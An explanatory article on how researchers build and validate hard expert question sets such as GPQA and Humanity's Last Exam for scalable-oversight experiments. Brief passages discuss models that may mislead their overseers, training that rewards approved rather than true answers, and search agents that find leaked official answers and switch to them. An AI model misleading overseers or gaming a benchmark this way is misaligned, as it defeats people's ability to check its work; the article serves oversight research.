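# Building question sets that experts can answer and non-experts with web search cannot

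## Why build questions that experts can answer and others cannot?

Researchers who test AI systems have written sets of exam questions that specialists in the subject mostly get right and skilled people from other fields mostly get wrong, even with half an hour and a search engine. The best-known set, GPQA, dates from 2023 and has 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its hardest part is now a standard test of new AI models' capabilities.

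GPQA was also meant for research on scalable oversight, the methods by which people supervise AI systems on tasks that the people cannot fully judge themselves. The paper says that the benchmark's difficulty "should enable realistic scalable oversight experiments", a line that Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) quote in *Safetywashing*, a study of AI safety tests.

### Judging an answer you could not have written

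Companies train chatbots partly by having people mark the answers they prefer, then shifting the model toward answers of that kind. This works as long as the people can tell a good answer from a bad one. An ordinary reader judging an answer about contract law or organic synthesis can only reward what sounds right. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) points out that this can go wrong without any intent to deceive, because such training doesn't distinguish true answers from those people merely approve of.

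The same difficulty occurs after training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the everyday case in which a person has one model's answer and must decide whether to accept it.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) say that a solution must keep supervision reliable after models reach roughly human level, including when a model has important knowledge that people lack or is acting to mislead them.

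Such a method is hard to test because it is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check, so nobody can tell whether it worked. Irving and Askell proposed practising on questions where the experimenter knows the answer and the judge does not. They were planning debates in which two sides argue for opposite answers before a lay judge. They wanted questions with a known true answer, plausible false answers, and a few facts that the judge can check. The debaters had to know more than the judge, and there had to be enough questions for statistically meaningful results. Irving and Askell noted a tension between these requirements, since the questions must be easy enough to have a known answer but hard enough for false answers to look plausible.

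### Sandwiching

Bowman and colleagues turned this idea into an experimental design, following a 2021 proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. In sandwiching, as she called it, non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, and experts take no part until the end, when they check the result. The model, in the middle, has most of the knowledge that the task needs but doesn't reliably give correct answers when simply asked. The non-experts understand the task and make an honest effort, but they lack some crucial knowledge or skill that the experts have.

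Bowman and colleagues take an example from Cotra about medical advice. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, along with outdated studies and a lot of nonsense from social media. People with no medical training try to get only sound advice from it, without asking a doctor or opening a textbook. They might phrase a question in many different ways and accept only the answers that stay consistent. Once they are satisfied, doctors grade the answers. If the doctors find faults, the researchers revise the method and try again. The goal is a method that works on the first attempt, because no doctor could grade the answers of a system more capable than any expert.

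*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses this design, applying it to people who want software but lack the expertise to check it. The paper measures results by the gap between what non-expert and expert supervision achieve.

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design in two ways for their own trial. Their non-experts could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and multiple-choice questions with known answers replaced the experts. Specialists settle the answer key (the answers that the question set's makers count as correct) in advance and take no part in the experiment itself. If the key is wrong, no participant will notice, and the experiment will record a correct, well-supervised answer as a failure.

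### The pattern of scores

For sandwiching to work, the scores on a question set have to fall in this order:

non-experts with web access < the model alone < experts

Non-experts working with the model should then score higher than the model alone and as close to the experts as possible. Beating the model matters because a person who copies all its answers will match its score without overseeing it at all.

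GPQA comes close to this pattern, according to figures in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), a later paper that uses the set. An expert validator is a specialist in the question's field who answers it without seeing the key. GPQA's expert validators scored 65%, or 74% after discounting errors that they themselves identified in hindsight. A non-expert validator is a skilled person from another field, usually with web access. GPQA's non-experts scored 34%, spending more than 30 minutes per question on average. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39% when the set came out, which put it between the two groups but only just above the non-experts.

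Each question has four options, so blind guessing earns 25%, and a rough correction for guessing shows the gap more clearly. Someone who knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses on the rest has an expected score of *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 34% then implies a *k* of about 12%, and a score of 65% implies about 53%. These are estimates at best, because people can often rule out an option or two.

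Experts have to score high because a low score alone would not show whether the questions were too hard for them or the answer key was wrong.

Non-experts get web access because a real overseer would have it. If an overseer can answer a question with ten minutes of searching, they don't need to judge whether to trust the model's answer, and a good result in an experiment may only show that people can look things up. A question has search resistance if a skilled non-expert with web access cannot reach the right answer within a stated time. The definition needs a time limit because a non-expert with a few years and a good library would become an expert.

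But a low non-expert score isn't enough. Irving and Askell give the example of a debate about a coin flip that only the debaters saw. The judge would do no better than chance, and no method of supervision could help, because the judge has nothing to check. Exam questions can have a similar problem. A question can be hard because it depends on an obscure fact (recall-bound) or because the steps to the answer are difficult (reasoning-bound). Non-experts could score the same 34% on either kind, but with a reasoning-bound question they can at least try to follow the steps.

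### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues wrote that it was "not immediately clear" that any existing task and model met these conditions. No system in 2022 broadly exceeded human ability, so they needed a task that careful people did badly alone but that an unreliable model could still help them with a great deal. They used two existing question sets, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, drawn largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY has questions about stories that ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but the participants got five minutes.

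Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the model's help and another 100 without it. The model was a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant from Anthropic. Participants could ask it anything and could reset the conversation to clear its earlier claims from memory, which let them cross-examine it. On MMLU, they learned to trust it on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Several found it useful to ask about each answer option separately as a true-or-false question.

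| | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, pooled votes | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored about ten points above its best solo result on both tasks. Compared with working alone, they gained 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues took this as evidence that researchers could study oversight with the models they already had. That seems right, although each figure for people comes from only four participants.

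They did not consider the method safe to rely on. Even when the pooled answer carried the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was correct only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

### What was wrong with the borrowed tasks

The people working alone had no web access, so their 57% on MMLU measures what they could answer from memory and common sense. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that questions like these are fairly common online, and their experiment did not measure how much a search engine would have raised the score.

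The questions were also too easy for some participants. Without help, one person in each group of five scored far higher than the other four, with 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, and beat the model's best result. Bowman and colleagues dropped both from the analysis. They suspected unusual gifts for trivia and speed-reading, though they could not fully rule out cheating. They had good reason to drop them, since a person who outscores the model isn't a non-expert in the sense the design requires. But, as they acknowledged, excluding the strongest participants makes it harder to see cases where the model's help does no good.

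Even the remaining four knew a fair amount, since 57% on MMLU means knowing about 43% of the answers by the same correction for guessing. That knowledge may explain much of the gain. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and found that people who reached the right answer on MMLU had sent the model fewer messages (4.5 on average) than people who reached the wrong one (5.6). In a replication the gap was wider (3.6 against 5.8). The paper's interpretation is that participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. Because people and the model know partly different things, combining their answers in this way can beat either alone, even if the people have no skill at catching the model's mistakes. The advantage shrinks as models come to know everything that the people know.

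That evidence is indirect. Hard questions would produce both longer conversations and more errors, and the pattern did not appear on QuALITY. But Recchia and colleagues also ran an experiment with 192 people, using two-option questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They picked these topics so that participants would have little knowledge to rely on. Alone, the participants scored 55%, barely above chance. The model's direct answers were right 75% of the time. With the model's help, the participants scored 71%, which is lower than if they had simply copied its direct answers.

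The 90% expert score for MMLU in the table is an estimate, as no panel of experts took the test. It comes from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which gives 89.8%. The paper used the scores of test-takers at the 95th percentile where such figures existed (about 87% for the US medical licensing exams) and "an educated guess" where they did not. The non-expert score is no more certain. The same paper reports 34.5% for unspecialised workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, which is far below the 57% of Bowman's participants. (Bowman and colleagues seem to have missed this figure, as they say they know of no other human scores on MMLU.) Non-expert scores evidently depend a lot on which non-experts take the test and how hard they try.

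*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) measured its ceiling properly by giving questions to fresh readers with no time limit, whose majority answer matched the key 93.5% of the time. But its experts and non-experts differ only in how long they have to read. Bowman's participants did well by asking the model for a quotation and then searching the story to confirm it, which someone can do with little time. Someone who doesn't know enough chemistry may find the right passage and still not understand it, and that is closer to the position of a person overseeing a system that knows more than they do.

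GPQA's design deals with most of this. Specialists attempted the questions, and so did non-experts who had the open web and plenty of time but lacked knowledge of the field.

### The main sets

- QuALITY (2021): 6,737 multiple-choice questions on long passages, about half of which most readers miss under a 45-second limit.
- GPQA (2023): 448 four-option science questions. Its 198-question subset, GPQA Diamond, keeps only those that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts missed.
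- Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (2025): 2,500 expert-written questions in more than 100 subjects, selected because AI models failed them.

Unlike the other two sets, HLE was built with a model filter, a rule that keeps a question only if current AI models get it wrong. This guarantees low scores for those models, but it gives no direct evidence about whether a skilled outsider with a search engine could answer the questions. Oversight researchers still use HLE. For example, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses both GPQA and HLE to create a gap in ability between its expert models and its judges.

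Such question sets are useful as tests of ability only for a limited time. They eventually saturate, meaning that top models score near the highest attainable mark and the scores no longer separate them.

Ren and colleagues think that using these sets to measure both capability and progress on safety has done harm. Across 26 chat models, scores on GPQA and QuALITY had rank correlations of 77.7% and 88.8% with general ability. A company can therefore build a more capable model and present its higher score as progress on safety. They suspect that much oversight research does the same. The complaint is fair where the evidence is a model's own score. It applies less to sandwiching, which uses that score only as a baseline and measures how much closer non-experts' answers get to the answer key with the model's help.

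## How does a question get from an expert's draft into the set?

For both GPQA and HLE, a specialist first writes a hard question and its answer. The organisers must then check whether the answer is right and whether the question is as hard as its writer believes. GPQA paid other people to answer each question. HLE first tried each question on AI models, and human reviewers then read the ones the models got wrong.

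### GPQA: other specialists sit the question

GPQA's writers were specialists in biology, physics and chemistry, and they also answered each other's questions. David Rein, the set's lead author, describes the procedure and its costs in a post on NYU's website. It went roughly like this:

1. An expert writes a question with four options and marks the correct one.
2. Another expert in the same field answers it without seeing the key, then sees the key and comments on the question.
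3. The writer revises the question.
4. A different expert in the field answers the revised version and comments too.
5. Three skilled people from other fields try the question with the web open.

The outsiders in step 5 could be accomplished scientists themselves. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, a discussion from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a speaker gives the example of physicists struggling with the chemistry questions.

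The whole set cost about $120,000, not counting Rein's own salary. Experts earned almost $100 an hour on average. Rein roughly estimates 30 minutes to write a question, 15 minutes for each of the two expert validators and 20 minutes for each of the three non-experts. That makes two hours, or about $200, per question, and three quarters of the money pays people to attempt the question rather than write it. In practice the non-experts spent over 35 minutes each, partly out of interest and partly because they could earn large bonuses for right answers.

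Fifteen minutes isn't long for an expert to spend on a question that is supposed to be hard for experts. Rein acknowledges that more time would help but thinks it could push the cost to high six or even seven figures. Recruiting was also difficult, because the people who know most usually have good jobs and don't need the extra income.

A physics question that critics picked out on Twitter shows how a flaw can survive these steps. It asked for the Kraus operators of a quantum state. Kraus operators are matrices that describe how a process such as noise changes a state. The first validator admitted to a careless mistake, accepted the writer's answer and said he liked the question a lot. The second validator objected that only processes, not states, have Kraus operators. By then the single round of revision was over, so the bad wording stayed in. Rein reports that the question also had a wrong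 coefficient. A physicist who contacted him after the release could still tell that the option marked correct was the right one.

### What the four scores measure

Across all submitted questions, before any filtering, expert validators agreed with the answer key 65% of the time. Since either the expert or the key may be wrong when they disagree, Rein treats the remaining 35% as an upper limit on the share of flawed questions.

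To narrow that down, his team read all the validators' comments. In 25% of the cases where validators disagreed with the key, they explicitly acknowledged or described a mistake of their own. A quarter of 35% is about 9%, and adding this to 65% gives the 74% that papers often quote. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* mistakenly attributes the difference between the two figures to questions the experts found to be flawed, but it comes from mistakes the experts found in their own answers.

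The 74% figure is a rate of agreement with the answer key, some of it reached in hindsight. Nobody actually scored 74%, so the figure is a poor stand-in for human performance. Rein instead uses it as a ceiling, because if up to 26% of the unfiltered questions contain mistakes, a model that scores above 74% on them may be getting better at predicting question writers' mistakes.

Non-experts scored 34%, which measures how far intelligence, effort and a search engine get someone without training in the field. The gap between this score and the experts' 65% is the main evidence that the questions need specialist knowledge.

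GPT-4 scored 39% with few-shot chain-of-thought prompting, according to the GPQA paper's summary, which Belshaw quotes on a personal blog. The prompt contains a few worked examples, and the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The GPQA paper concluded from this score that the set would remain useful for oversight research on much stronger models. It did for a while. The speaker in Epoch AI's discussion puts GPQA's saturation in the winter of 2025, about two years after its release.

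### The rule for Diamond

Companies usually report results on GPQA Diamond, the 198-question subset. For a question to be included, most of the non-experts had to get it wrong and both expert validators had to get it right. By Rein's own account, a question could also meet the expert requirement if one validator answered correctly and the other made "a clear demonstrable mistake". Most descriptions of the subset, including the one in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), leave out this exception.

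With three non-experts, "most" means at least two. If half of all skilled non-experts could answer a question, there would still be a one in two chance that at least two of the three would miss it. The rule removes many of the easier questions, but it can't guarantee that any particular question is hard for non-experts.

The selection also makes the headline scores unsuitable for Diamond, although people often cite them for it. For example, *All evaluations*, a list of benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives the experts' score on Diamond as 65%, which is actually their score on the unfiltered pool. The original validators' score on Diamond's 198 questions wouldn't be fair either, because their right answers decided which questions got in. A fair expert score would require giving Diamond to new experts.

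GPT-4's score also depends on the subset. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card*, from March 2024, lists GPT-4 at 35.7% on Diamond with no worked examples in the prompt. It also gives 60–80% for graduate-level experts and about 50% for Anthropic's own Claude 3 Opus.

### HLE: models first, then reviewers

HLE's organisers, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, wanted far more subjects than GPQA's three. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed questions. Contributors submitted each question with its answer, a detailed solution, and their name and affiliation. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options, and the rest need a short exact answer.

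The numbers shrank at each stage:

- Writers made more than 70,000 attempts to get a question past the AI models.
- About 13,000 questions succeeded and went to human reviewers.
- About 6,000 remained as candidates after review and revision, a figure that appears in the *Nature* version of the paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).
- The public set has 2,500 questions. The organisers also keep a private set, so that they can detect models that have merely learned the public questions.

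The 70,000 attempts probably include repeated tries at the same question, because writers could change a question and try again. The organisers encouraged this when a model reached the right answer by bad reasoning. Writers might, for instance, add answer options to make a lucky guess less likely.

The model filter used four models for questions with images and six for questions with text only. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass with one model right, to allow for luck. One of these models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, also did the marking, by comparing each answer with the writer's key. (If the key itself was wrong, a model that answered correctly counted as having failed.)

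A model may still be able to answer a question that passed this filter, since it can get the same question wrong on one try and right on the next. OpenAI's o1 was one of the filter models and still scored 8% on the finished set.

Human review came next. The reviewers had graduate degrees and chose submissions in their own fields. In the first round, which resembled peer review at a journal, each question received between one and three reviews. Reviewers gave a score from 0 to 5 and wrote comments to help the writer improve the question. Their instructions asked them to check, among other things, that:

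- the question was at graduate level, or at least hard enough to be worth including
- it had one objectively correct answer, and did not ask for a proof, an explanation or a moral judgement
- it was original, and a web search would not turn up the answer
- the models really had answered wrongly, because the automatic marking sometimes rejected a correct answer

In the second round, the organisers and the most thorough first-round reviewers scored the remaining questions again, with access to the earlier comments. The organisers then approved the final selection.

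The list gives little weight to whether the writer's answer was right. Reviewers were supposed to check that it made sense as a possible response, but under the instructions it was "okay" if they lacked the background or if solving the question would take more than five minutes. The organisers expected a whole review to take three to five minutes. A reviewer with doubts could mark the question "unsure", but nobody had to work out the answer independently.

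There was a practical reason for this. GPQA needed two validators per question, but only in three large sciences. One HLE question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and others cover Biblical Hebrew pronunciation and classical ballet. Finding two people who can answer each of these without help would be much harder.

The organisers tried to make up for this by checking samples more thoroughly. Before the release they ran two rounds of audits, in which students from top US universities tried to solve questions in full. Phan and colleagues report a sample of 300 questions per round, while the *Nature* version reports 200. When an auditor disagreed with the key, the auditor, the organisers and the question's author discussed it until they agreed. After the first round the organisers removed or revised questions with similar faults, such as answers that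 depended on rounding. Both versions of the paper give a final expert disagreement rate of 15.4%.

Corrections continued after the release. The organisers invited the public to report errors through a "bug bounty" and checked each report by hand, with help from the question's author where appropriate. They also removed questions that were easy to answer with a web search.

### What expert agreement proves

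If two experts guess at random among four options, both will choose the keyed answer 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of the time, or about 6%. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation when two experts independently choose the keyed answer.

The share of agreements that are pure luck is smaller still. By the correction for guessing used earlier, a score of 65% means that experts knew about 53% of the answers and guessed the other 47%. If the two validators' gaps in knowledge are unrelated, both are right on 0.65², or 42%, of the questions, and both are right by guessing on (0.47/4)², or 1.4%. Lucky pairs therefore make up about 3% of all agreements. If both validators have exactly the same gaps, the figure rises to about 5%. The key may still be correct after a lucky agreement, but nobody except the writer has really checked it.

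Shared mistakes are a bigger worry, because experts in a field read the same textbooks. If 60% of specialists hold a false belief and a writer bases a key on it, two validators will both confirm the wrong key 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, almost six times the rate for guessing. A validator who knows better will be marked wrong. Checking for agreement between experts is therefore a good way to catch one writer's slip, but it will often miss an error that is common in the field.

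Two experts can also choose the same option for different reasons. The first validator of the Kraus question pointed out that a solver could reach the answer by eliminating options that failed certain mathematical conditions. An expert can use this method to show that the keyed option is the best of the four even if the question doesn't make sense as written, which was true of the Kraus question.

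Rein estimates that between 74% and 100% of the questions in Diamond are objectively correct. He guesses that validators rarely confirm an answer key by mistake, which would put the true figure near the top of that range, but he calls this "just an intuition". The only way he can think of to measure it is to have writers and validators discuss each question to see whether they understood it the same way.

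All of this concerns blind agreement, where the expert commits to an answer before seeing the key. Agreement after seeing the key is weaker evidence, because an expert who has just learned that the key is B will naturally look for their own mistake and may look less hard for the writer's. Diamond's exception lets in questions where one expert agreed with the key blind and the other made a mistake that may have been noticed only after seeing the key. Rein doesn't say how many questions got in this way.

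Still, GPQA's validators do not seem to have given in easily. In three quarters of the disagreements, they neither admitted nor described a mistake, even though they had the answer key by then. Describing a specific slip, such as a dropped sign, is also better evidence than deferring to the writer.

HLE relied much more on the weaker kind of check. Its reviewers had the writer's answer and solution from the start, so their approval shows that the answer looked plausible to someone with relevant training. The audits were a stronger test, but their disagreement rate also depends on what happened after the auditors saw the key. Phan and colleagues show how much this matters in a separate check of biology, chemistry and health questions. The disagreement rate was about 18% after several reviewers had looked at each question and its writer had been able to reply, but it would have been 25% if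 one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question.

They defend the lower figure by arguing that a lone reviewer can miss something. In several cases, another reviewer found crucial evidence, such as a decades-old paper, that supported the answer key. The argument is reasonable and also applies to GPQA's validators, who had 15 minutes and could not confer. But an author defending their own question isn't neutral, and some of the seven-point difference may come from persuasion rather than evidence.

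For the same reason, HLE's figure of 15.4% doesn't show that its answer key has fewer errors than GPQA's, for which the figure is 26%. GPQA's figure comes mostly from blind answers to unfiltered drafts, while HLE's comes from a finished set after discussion with the authors.

Models' answers can also help find bad answer keys. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* ranks 19,164 questions from various benchmarks by how strongly the pattern of models' answers suggests the key is wrong. The 874 most suspicious include six of the 165 Diamond questions in the analysis. A random ordering would put seven or eight there, so Diamond doesn't look unusually bad.

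On these six questions, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger models converged on the same "wrong" option. This pattern could result from a mistaken answer key or from a wrong option designed to mislead anyone with partial knowledge, which GPQA's writers were trying to create. A specialist has to check each question to determine which explanation is correct.

### Hourly pay and prizes

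HLE's organisers split a $500,000 prize pool, giving $5,000 to each of the 50 best questions and $500 to each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. The pool comes to $200 per public question, which matches Rein's rough figure for GPQA. But HLE's prize money all went to question writers, whereas most of GPQA's money went to people who tested the questions.

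At most 550 questions won a prize, so at least 1,950 of the 2,500 public questions won nothing. For most contributors the main reward was co-authorship, which they could earn with one question that was just good enough. The organisers awarded the prizes for quality, which gave ambitious writers a reason to aim higher. Each question also carried its writer's name, which probably discouraged careless work. Some writers were careless anyway, and the auditors learned to treat a writer's low acceptance rate as a warning sign.

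The order of the steps matters as much as the money. For GPQA, a colleague first tried to solve the writer's question and explained what was wrong with it. For HLE, the writer first had to produce a question that the models answered incorrectly, and could keep revising it until they did. Writers who do this learn what models get wrong, which isn't necessarily what requires expertise.

HLE's procedure also favours questions that only their writers can check. If someone asks about an unpublished result from their own laboratory, the models will probably answer incorrectly, and a reviewer with five minutes is unlikely to find a fault. Phan and colleagues deliberately included such questions to test knowledge that isn't readily available online, and they acknowledge that outside reviewers often struggle to verify them. Such a question would have been harder to get into GPQA, where two other specialists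 had to attempt each question on their own.

| | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|
| Who is paid, and for what | Experts, almost $100 an hour on average, for writing and attempting questions; non-experts also get bonuses for right answers | Writers of the 550 best questions, $500 or $5,000 each; every writer with an accepted question can be a co-author |
| Who checks the key | Two experts in the same field, who answer before they see it | Reviewers who see it from the start and need not solve the question; student auditors, on samples; the public, after release |
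| Who tests difficulty | Three non-experts with web access | Four to six AI models, then reviewers by their own judgement |

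## How is it shown that searching does not help?

Whether searching helps with a question depends on who is searching. A biologist who looks up an unfamiliar chemical reaction will probably understand the page, while a historian may not. Anyone who claims that a question resists searching therefore has to state who searched, for how long, with what tools and in what year. GPQA reports that around 2023, skilled people from other fields scored 34% after spending about half an hour on each question with web access.

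This shows that searching wasn't enough. How much it helped is unknown, because GPQA had no comparison group of non-experts without web access. If such a group had scored 26%, web access would have added eight points.

### Choosing the non-experts

Any question set looks resistant to search when it is tested on weak searchers. GPQA's non-experts could be accomplished scientists, and a physicist can usually follow at least the outline of a chemistry paper. By contrast, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested how much AI helps novices with hard biology questions. Ten people answered the written questions, and most had studied subjects such as English, psychology or film. They alternated between using AI models and using only the ordinary web.

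Novices with only web access scored 5% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 22% for experts. Each question asks for every true statement in a list of at least four, so a random guess has at most a 1 in 16 chance of being right, or about 6%. Searching seems to have hardly helped these novices. Other non-experts, such as physicists, might have done better.

More time probably wouldn't have helped the novices. They had up to 90 minutes per question, compared with 15 to 30 for the experts, and recorded their best guess every half hour. Without AI, their scores stayed mostly flat between guesses. People with no background apparently get whatever they can from a search fairly early. That may not be true of GPQA's non-experts, who knew enough science to learn something useful in an extra hour.

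Deciding how to pay non-experts is harder now that chatbots are widely available. GPQA offered them large bonuses for right answers, which gave them a reason to keep searching. Zhang and colleagues paid a flat $28 an hour, and they argue that this left participants little reason to use AI secretly. But it also left them little reason to persist with a question that looked hopeless, and when people give up early, the question seems harder to answer by searching than it is.

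The rules about AI also have to be more specific. Google often puts an AI-written summary above its search results, so permission to "use the web" now includes some AI help by default. Zhang and colleagues had participants in the web-only condition use Google's "Web" tab, which omits the summary. They logged all AI use on their own platform but couldn't rule out chatbot use elsewhere.

### What three validators can show

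To get into GPQA Diamond, a question has to defeat at least two of its three non-experts. If each of them has a chance *p* of answering correctly, and they work independently, the question passes with probability

(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)²

The first term is the chance that all three fail, and the second is the chance that exactly one succeeds.

Suppose searching helps so little with a question that non-experts can only guess among the four options. Then *p* is 1/4, and the question passes 27/64 + 27/64 = 84% of the time. In the other 16% of cases, two or three guesses are right and the organisers lose a good question.

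A question that non-experts get right half the time also passes half the time, so the rule separates the two kinds of question rather poorly. If the drafts contain equal numbers of both kinds, 37% of the questions that pass will be ones that non-experts get right half the time.

The validators' own scores can't be used to measure how hard Diamond is for outsiders, because a question passed only if at most one of the three validators answered it correctly. Validators who guessed at everything would average 17% on the questions that passed. Validators with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly would average 25%, the same score as guessing on four-option questions that hadn't been filtered. Measuring the difficulty would require giving Diamond to new outsiders.

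Hiring more validators helps only if the rule for accepting questions also changes. If a question passes when most non-expert validators get it wrong, one that non-experts get right half the time will pass half the time, for any odd number of validators. The table compares Diamond's rule with two stricter ones.

| Chance that one non-expert is right | Passes if at least 2 of 3 fail | Passes if all 3 fail | Passes if at least 6 of 9 fail |
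|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (pure guessing) | 84% | 42% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 25% |
| 75% | 16% | 2% | 1% |

Requiring all three validators to fail removes most of the easier questions but also discards more than half of the fully resistant ones. Nine validators do much better, but the six extra people would add about $200 to the cost of each question, based on Rein's rough figures of 20 minutes per person and $100 an hour. Each GPQA question already cost roughly $200 to write and check.

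### QuALITY's 45 seconds

QuALITY used a far cheaper test that limited time instead of expertise. Pang and colleagues wanted questions that nobody could answer by skimming the story or searching it for a keyword. They had five online workers attempt each question. Each worker read the question and its four options, with no time limit, and then pressed a button to open the story. After 40 seconds the story disappeared, and the worker had five more seconds to choose. If most of the five got it wrong, the question went into the hard half of the set. Including bonuses, this cost less than $2 per question, compared with roughly $100 for GPQA's three non-experts.

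Pang and colleagues also checked that the workers were trying. One question in ten was a catch question that a quick keyword search could answer, such as who spoke a particular line. Workers got 84% of these right. Catch questions would also suit tests with web access, where a low score can otherwise come from lazy searching as easily as from hard questions.

Whether a question was labelled hard depended partly on how practised the workers were. They answered 39.5% of the ordinary questions correctly in the first round and 58.4% in the last, probably because they had found better ways to search. Pang and colleagues also dropped 11 workers for low accuracy, most of them early on, which may explain part of the rise. If every question had been of average difficulty, about 69% would have counted as hard in the first round and only 35% in the last.

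A time limit is a reasonable test for reading questions, since the answer is in the story and the worker can't find it fast enough. It wouldn't work for GPQA, because a physicist with 45 seconds would fail almost any chemistry question, including questions they could answer with ten minutes on Wikipedia.

### Letting a model do the searching

HLE had no panel of non-experts to try its questions with web search, so the organisers used AI models instead. Phan and colleagues call a question potentially searchable if a model got it right with search tools and wrong without them. They looked for such questions using search versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, along with Perplexity's Sonar search models. They then checked each flagged question by hand and removed those whose answers were easy to find on the web.

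In April 2025, Phan and colleagues announced that the public set had shrunk from 2,700 questions to 2,500. The reduction reflects both this audit and corrections of reported errors, and some replacement questions came from a reserve, so the number of searchable questions is unclear. They also reported that models scored about the same on both versions. This is little evidence of whether the audit worked, because it removed questions that the models already got wrong without search.

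Unlike GPQA, the audit compares the same model's performance on each question with and without the web. It is also cheap enough to run on thousands of questions. But it only catches questions whose answers the model manages to find. If GPT-4o used a poor query and missed the right page, the question stayed in, even if a skilled human searcher would have found the answer quickly. A model could also guess better on its second try without any help from the search, but this matters less because a person looked at every flagged question.

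Later results suggest that the audit removed little beyond questions that could be answered with a quick lookup. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three of Perplexity's search agents on the 2,500-question version in May and June 2025, weeks after the audit. One of them, Sonar Deep Research, scored roughly three times as high with search as without it. Unlike a simple search tool, a search agent can run many queries in a row and reason about what it finds. Ten minutes with a search box may well not help a person answer HLE questions, but this kind of searching clearly helped the agent.

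### BrowseComp, where the search is the hard part

GPQA questions are meant to stay hard even after someone has found the relevant pages, whereas questions in OpenAI's BrowseComp (2025) are meant to be hard because those pages are difficult to find. BrowseComp's 1,266 questions cover subjects from entertainment to geography. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the question writers aimed for questions that are hard to solve but have short, easily verified answers. BrowseComp's makers also confirmed that existing systems failed on the questions, including ChatGPT with browsing and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent.

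BrowseComp questions are search-resistant by the definition used so far, because a skilled person with half an hour would probably fail to answer most of them. But if an AI system gives that person an answer and the page it came from, they can check it without any training in the subject. A physicist given an answer to a GPQA chemistry question can't check it this way. A low score for people with web access therefore doesn't show whether the answers are only hard to find or also hard to check.

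### How search resistance wears off

Search agents have improved quickly since then. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.73% on BrowseComp as a single agent and 86.57% as a team of several. The same questions had been hard for the search tools of early 2025, which are now out of date.

The web also changes, most damagingly when people post the questions with their answers. Han and colleagues use the term search-time contamination for cases where an agent searching for help with a question finds the question itself and its official answer. They ran Perplexity's three agents on HLE, GPQA and SimpleQA (a set of short factual questions) and checked the address of every page the agents retrieved. They counted a question as contaminated if one of those addresses belonged to Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, and contained the name of the question set.

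All three agents came across such pages for about 3.4% of HLE questions, about 1% of SimpleQA questions and between 2% and 4% of GPQA questions. In one case, an agent worked out a wrong answer, then found the official one and switched to it. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15 points.

For HLE, a loss of 15 points on 3.4% of the questions lowers the total score by only about half a point, so such leaks explain very little of Sonar Deep Research's threefold gain. But as Han and colleagues point out, small differences can decide which model ranks first on HLE, where OpenAI's o3 led its o4-mini by 2.2 points. Their check was also crude, because it missed copies on sites other than Hugging Face and would have counted any Hugging Face address containing the letters "hle", even one for a dataset about athletes.

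To look for leaks elsewhere, they limited the agents to pages from before each set's release. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell below those with the full web but stayed well above those with no web access. So most of the useful material already existed when the questions came out, though pages published since then also helped. Those newer pages might contain leaked answers or just new research. The date filter also misses undated pages.

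The usual precautions didn't prevent this. Both HLE and GPQA restrict access to their official versions on Hugging Face, but other users had uploaded their own copies. Some had cut out the canary string, a marker that lets AI companies find a test set and remove it from their training data.

The agents scored about the same on GPQA with the full web, with no web, and with only Hugging Face. Han and colleagues suggest that the models could already answer most of the questions from memory, so searching could not add much. If so, the similar scores do not show that GPQA resists search. Testing that in this way would require a model that searches well but does badly on the questions alone.

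A follow-up used a stricter definition of a leak. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, separated three things that an agent may come across:

- a search result that points to a question set or an exam site
- a page with the question's wording or its source, but no answer
- a page with both the question and its answer

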